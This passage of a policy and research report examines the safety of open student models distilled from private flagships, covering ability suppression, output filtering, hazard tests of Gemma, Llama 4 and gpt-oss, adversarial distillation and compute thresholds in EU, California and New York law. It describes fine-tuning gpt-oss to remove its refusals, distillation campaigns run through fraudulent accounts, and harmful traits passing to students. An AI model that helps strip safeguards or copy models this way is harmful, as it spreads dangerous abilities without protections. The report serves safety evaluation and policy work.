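Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

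Damaged weights = (1 − m) · (suppressed weights) + m · s · (random noise)

Here m sets how much of the original remains and s sets the strength of the noise. A higher m made relearning slower but required more computation to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much computation. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

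A developer that already plans to distil its flagship might add little to its costs by suppressing an ability first. But Meta could not have combined this method with the shortcut it used for Maverick, which reused probabilities that Behemoth computed before anyone could have suppressed an ability in the finished model. A copy of Behemoth with the ability suppressed would have had to process Maverick's training text again, cancelling the saving.

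The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the damage-and-repair method to Gemma 2 2B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used in pre-training. They also gave each student the same design as its teacher, so the method still needs testing with a large flagship and a much smaller student.

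### Filtering the teacher's outputs

A developer can more simply leave out an ability by removing it from the student's training data. This works best when the student learns only from written answers, because the developer chooses the questions and can inspect every answer. About three-quarters of DeepSeek's samples were mathematics and code, for example, so R1's students were trained much less on other subjects.

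A filter can miss unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes student models trained only on R1's safe responses to harmful requests that still gave harmful responses. In some of the reasoning traces, R1 did not identify the request as harmful, wavered over whether to help, or mentioned dangerous details before refusing. The researchers then filtered out these traces too, and concluded that even mild wavering might account for much of the remaining harm.

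Filtering for particular words can also miss traits that leave no visible sign in the data. The number-list experiments show that such data can pass on a trait when the teacher and student share a starting model. Ordinary prose may even carry traits between unrelated models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which this happened.

A developer who trains on soft targets has to consider the teacher's probabilities as well as the text. Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the digit 3 showed that those probabilities can contain information about an ability that the training examples leave out. Suppressing the ability in the teacher first, as Lee and colleagues did, removes much of that information. A developer could also exclude selected tokens from the loss, as Tang and colleagues did with the names of animals, but few dangerous abilities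 correspond to a short list of words.

### Rebuilding what was left out

The main objection to leaving out an ability is that a user can put it back. Anyone can retrain an open model, and a student with strong general skills may need few examples to learn a related one. Lee and colleagues' results support part of this objection, because even the models that had never seen the unwanted material could learn it when the researchers supplied it. Removing an ability therefore makes it harder to acquire, but not impossible.

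How hard it is for a user to add what was left out of a student depends on what is missing. A student that can already program well has most of what it needs to learn a particular kind of hacking. General skill helps less with obscure facts, because a model usually cannot work them out by reasoning. The user has to find the facts and either train the student on them or put them in the prompt. Giving the student a search engine may be enough if the facts are easy to find online, but leaving them out is a bigger obstacle if only a few specialists know them.

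Lee and colleagues' experiments don't establish how large that obstacle would be for a modern open model. The models in their language experiment had 100 million parameters, while Gemma 3 27B has more than 200 times as many, and a more capable student might relearn faster. A direct test would distil two capable students from the same flagship, suppressing the ability in the teacher for only one of them, and measure how much data and computation a skilled user needs to bring that student's ability up to the other's level.

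## Hazard tests and rules for distilled open models

A developer that publishes a student model cannot stop people from retraining it, so it has to judge before releasing it what the model could help them do. For Gemma 3, Google relied partly on tests of other models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives the heuristic that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often provides enough assurance for less capable ones. Google therefore ran a "streamlined" set of tests on Gemma 3 and reserved detailed assessments of dangerous abilities for models that might pose a heightened risk.

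### Judging a student by tests of a larger model

Google's heuristic amounts to a chain of two inequalities:

Student's ability < larger model's ability < dangerous level

Ability here means the most that a skilled person could get a model to do in a hazardous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose the dangerous level on some test is 70 and the larger teacher model scores 60. A student known to be weaker must also score below 70, so testing it separately would add little.

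However, a student can be weaker overall and still match the larger model in the field that matters. Gemma 3 27B, for example, nearly matched Gemini 2.0 Pro in mathematics but fell far behind it in recalling facts. A small model will usually do poorly on a hazardous task that depends on rare facts, but it may come close to its teacher on one that depends mostly on reasoning or programming. General benchmarks are therefore not enough to establish the first inequality.

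The larger model's score must also measure what it can do without safeguards. If a company considers its flagship acceptable only because it can filter requests and watch for misuse, that judgement does not apply to a student model that people can download.

Fine-tuning can also make this reasoning fail. If an outsider raised the student's score from 50 to 65 by training it on hazardous material, the student would exceed the larger model's tested score of 60. The conclusion that the student is below the dangerous level would still be right if that level were 70, but wrong if it were 62. A developer could guard against this by fine-tuning the larger model in the same way before testing it.

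The heuristic doesn't help when the larger model is dangerous. If the flagship scores 80 on a hazard test, the student could score 50 or 75. This situation has already arisen. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology by August 2025. A developer that withholds a flagship because it is dangerous therefore has to test the students directly.

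### The tests Google and Meta reported

Google sent Gemma 3 a large number of synthetic adversarial requests and had human raters check its answers for breaches of Google's safety policies. Google described the violation rate as low. Because Gemma 3 was better at science than its predecessors, Google also gave it multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and a similar test on chemical hazards. It judged Gemma 3's knowledge in these fields to be low but published no scores.

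That result fits Gemma 3's generally poor recall of facts. But a person with a search engine can supply many of the facts a model lacks, so a quiz without tools may understate what a person and the model could do together. When Wallace and colleagues tried to maximise another open model's ability in biology, most of the improvement came from web browsing and from removing refusals.

The low violation rate is also limited because it covers only the model as Google released it. Wallace and colleagues criticise this common way of testing open models, since a determined attacker can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* has no results for a version fine-tuned like this.

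Google has published less safety evidence for Gemma 4 than for Gemma 3, even though Gemma 4 is far more capable. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini models. Google ran them without safety filters and found minimal policy violations at every size, with few unjustified refusals. Testing without filters is the right choice for an open model, since users can leave the filters out. But the report gives no results for weapons knowledge, cyberattacks or fine-tuned versions. Gemma 4 31B scored 36.0 on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of command-line work, while Gemma 3 27B scored 4.0. Command-line skill is useful for both ordinary programming and hacking, so Gemma 3's low hazard results are a poor guide to Gemma 4's hazards.

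Behemoth was still in training when Meta released Llama 4, so Meta could not have relied on a finished evaluation of it. The Llama 4 model cards instead describe tests of the released models. Meta examined whether they could meaningfully help people plan attacks with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and whether they could automate cyberattacks or exploit security flaws. It concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes through cyberattacks. The cards give no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came to Meta's limits.

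Meta had set out those limits two months earlier, in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Under the framework, Meta stops developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, unless it can reduce the risk. It does not release a model that would give an attacker significant help. These limits concern a model's effects, so they are the same whether or not the model learned from a teacher.

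### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI has published a much more detailed hazard study of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. It released the weights of this 117-billion-parameter model and a smaller version in August 2025. According to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI trained both with reinforcement learning and with techniques "informed by" o3 and its other leading private models. Those techniques could include distillation from o3, or OpenAI may only have reused methods it had developed for o3. Either way, the study is relevant to small models distilled from a withheld teacher, because it compares an open model directly with a stronger private one from the same company.

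Before the release, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 with its refusals removed. For cybersecurity, they used the standard o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time on those tests.

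OpenAI's internal standard for these tests has a level called High, which a model reaches in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High in both fields. The table combines the results of Wallace and colleagues with the human scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
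|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Lower | Above the expert baseline |
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in print | 1 point higher | Above the 80th percentile, below the experts' consensus answers |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Below the median expert |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Below the 80th percentile |
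| Four biology tests by SecureBio | Similar on average | Not given |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not given |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not given |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. Google's heuristic would have led to the same conclusion, since o3 was below High and gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3. But the heuristic still needs checking, because gpt-oss was about level with o3 on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. If o3 had been just below High, a small advantage in one skill could have put gpt-oss over the threshold.

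OpenAI's two documents rank the models slightly differently. The model card puts o3 first on the test of practical knowledge, while Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead. They tested a near-final version, whereas the card reports on the released one. The card also describes a wider assessment by SecureBio, which included longer tasks and manual testing. In that assessment, the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short of o3 in overall reliability and depth. The gap may therefore be larger in extended work than in short questions.

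Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Part of the biology gain came from ending refusals, which had given the released model a score of zero on the long-form questions. In cybersecurity there were no refusals to remove, and the gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. Most of the remaining failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so extra practice with hacking problems added little.

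A related comparison suggests that leaving out some of the training text on a subject may not remove much ability. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related text in the pre-training data for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a private model with similar scores on general tests. After Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well in biology. Halving the text is a much weaker measure than removing it or suppressing an ability before distillation, as Lee and colleagues did, so the result doesn't show that those methods would fail.

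The study probably does not establish the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools simple, and that more pre-training on the filtered documents might have brought further gains. They also warn that harmful abilities often depend on combining knowledge, which reinforcement learning may not supply. But OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the work and made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI adopted 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

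These results date from August 2025, when even o3 could not break into the simulated networks unaided. They are weak evidence about a model distilled from a 2026 flagship, but a developer could repeat the comparison with such a model.

### Distillation by outsiders

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents distillation by outsiders as a safety problem because people who copy a flagship's abilities also acquire those useful for causing harm. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which students trained on programming and defensive security did better when they learned from a teacher's exact reasoning than when they learned from summaries. This agrees with the results in *The Distillation Game*, and it matters for safety because many defensive security skills are also useful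 to an attacker.

Anthropic had made a similar argument in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data such campaigns collect by about 90 to 99%.

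The experiments on inherited refusals partly support this argument, since distillation often made students less safe. But some refusals pass from teacher to student, so an outsider's copy might keep some safeguards. The outsider can also add safety training.

Both companies have a commercial interest in keeping rivals from copying their models, and the defences have a downside for users. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, because the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears there.

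The companies' complaint does not cover students that a developer distils from its own flagship. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and "unauthorized" use of one model's outputs to train another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry body's brief, separates authorised distillation from the adversarial kind, and Anthropic calls it legitimate for a company to make smaller versions of its own models. The US Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in August, is aimed at foreign adversaries.

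However, anyone who downloads an open student that has acquired a dangerous ability can remove its refusals, whether or not the teacher's owner approved the distillation. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without lowering its scores on tests such as GPQA. The argument that abilities spread without safeguards therefore applies to a company's own open students too.

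The company can take precautions that an outsider might not. It can leave hazardous subjects out of the training material, suppress an ability in the teacher before distillation, test the student after hostile fine-tuning, and keep the student private if the results are bad. But it can also transfer more ability than an outsider could, because it has the flagship's logits. Other developers may also use the open student as a teacher. The full reasoning of the gpt-oss models is visible, for example, so developers can train on it without getting around any protection.

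A developer may still publish students of its flagship, but it should judge each student by what that student can do once its refusals are gone.

### The risk a release adds

Google and OpenAI both defended their releases partly by pointing to models that were already available. The usual term for what they were estimating is marginal risk:

Marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

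A new open model with dangerous abilities adds little risk if an attacker could get the same help from an existing one. Google wrote that releasing Gemma 3 would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape", given the number of larger, powerful open models. R1, for example, had been available for two months and had a higher Chatbot Arena rating than Gemma 3 27B.

OpenAI tested its version of this claim by comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with existing open models on biology tests. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest, but on most tests at least one existing open model scored nearly as high. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged 3 to 5 points more than the May 2025 version of R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They probably overstated that amount, because they did not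 fine-tune the competing models for the same purpose.

More recent figures show how quickly open models catch up in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. A closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

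By this measure, a small student that falls well short of Kimi K3.1 Pro would add nothing to what the public can already download. A student as good as the best closed model would give the public open access to that level of ability perhaps three months early, if open models keep up their recent pace. Three months could matter in fields such as cybersecurity, where defenders need time to fix the flaws that new models find.

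These lags don't directly measure marginal risk. The index measures general ability, and a student might lead other open models by more in a hazardous skill. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A student of a withheld teacher might even have an ability that no other public model has, open or closed.

Size also affects the comparison. In the user ratings reproduced in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the open models rated above Gemma 4 31B have between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Gemma 4 31B takes up about 19 gigabytes after compression, so a person can run it at home, where no cloud provider can see how it is used. A larger open model with the same abilities isn't a perfect substitute for someone who wants to run a model this way. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors their tests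 did not measure.

The most serious objection to the marginal argument is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a hazard test and the dangerous level is 60. If ten developers each release a model two points better than the last, the tenth reaches 60, though each developer could truthfully say that its release added only two points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. The marginal argument therefore holds only for a model whose release would not help push open models past a dangerous level.

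### How much computing a student's training took

Laws on advanced AI mostly define the models they cover by the amount of computing used to train them. Distillation makes this criterion hard to apply, because some of a student model's ability may come from computing its developer used for the teacher.

Much depends on what a law counts, as a hypothetical case shows. An American company with annual revenue above $500 million uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a flagship with 500 billion active parameters, which it keeps private. It then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on the flagship's soft targets for 14 trillion tokens, the amount Google used for Gemma 3 27B, and publishes the student's weights. By the rule of thumb used for Maverick, training the student takes 6 × 30 billion × 14 trillion operations, and the flagship's forward passes take another 2 × 500 billion × 14 trillion.

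| Computing counted | Operations | Above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ | Above the American threshold of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Student's training and flagship's passes | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Both of these and the flagship's training | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Recital 111, the count includes all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The flagship's passes seem to fit that description, because their only purpose is to improve the student. Counting them would put the student in the invented case over the threshold. The recital does not list the training of a teacher, but including it would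 not change that result.

A different method of distillation would change the result. If the company had trained the same student on ordinary text and then on 4.3 billion tokens of the flagship's written answers (the amount DeepSeek used for R1's students), the flagship would have accounted for only about 4 × 10²¹ operations. The student would have stayed well under the threshold, even if it had learned just as much from those answers.

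A company with a model over the threshold can follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to the act's requirements published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. For example, the company can skip independent outside evaluations. To qualify, the model must do no better than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference that would foreseeably increase the risk, including in its safeguards or in how people can use it.

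This is a stricter version of Google's heuristic. The invented student would probably meet the benchmark condition, since it is much smaller than the flagship. The other condition is harder to meet, because the company assessed a flagship it controls and is releasing a student that anyone can modify. The code also requires the company to know the earlier model well, and treats this as met if the company built that model itself. Someone who distilled another company's flagship through an API would rarely know enough about it to use the allowance.

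California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The invented student had its own starting weights, so training it did not modify the flagship, and the flagship's computing would probably not count. Even if the flagship's passes counted, the total would be below 10²⁶. The student is not a frontier model under SB 53 unless a court or regulator decides that training on the flagship's outputs makes it a modified version of the flagship.

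**New York.** The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) quotes a clause in the state's original RAISE Act that also covered any model made "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the speed Meta reported for Behemoth's training and an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the invented student's own training would cost about $3.6 million, or about $23 million with the flagship's passes included. The original act would therefore have covered the student only if the passes counted.

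The clause on distilled models does not appear to have survived. Governor Hochul signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text on the New York State Senate's website repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with a new one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and an article by IRMI both give a definition based on 10²⁶ operations and don't mention distilled models. An article in the National Law Review describes distilled models as covered after the amendments, but it predates the signing and its definition matches the original act, so the later accounts are more likely to be right.

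The deleted clause addressed a gap, since a small student can acquire much of a flagship's ability in some fields with about a hundredth of the computing. But the clause would have been difficult to apply. The National Law Review article describes knowledge distillation as training a smaller model with "similar capabilities" to the larger one. Gemma 3 27B is similar to Gemini 2.0 Pro in some fields but not in others, so a developer could have argued that their capabilities were similar or that they weren't.

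New York would still regulate the company in the invented case, because the flagship is a frontier model. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, the company would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its frontier models, including risks from using them internally. It would also have to send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Using a flagship to train an open student is arguably internal use, so a careful company might cover distillation in those assessments.

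The public would learn less, because the company could release the student without publishing a transparency report on either model. A developer must publish one when it deploys a frontier model, but the company never deploys the flagship, and the student is not a frontier model. If someone used the student in an attack, the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours would probably not apply, because it concerns incidents involving frontier models. The fines are also modest for a company of this size. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

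New York's definition of catastrophic risk also contains a test of marginal risk, though a narrower one than Google and OpenAI used. The definition excludes the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could point to a textbook or a public website, but not to other companies' open models. If the law covered Gemma at all, Google could not rely on this exclusion by arguing that larger open models were already available.
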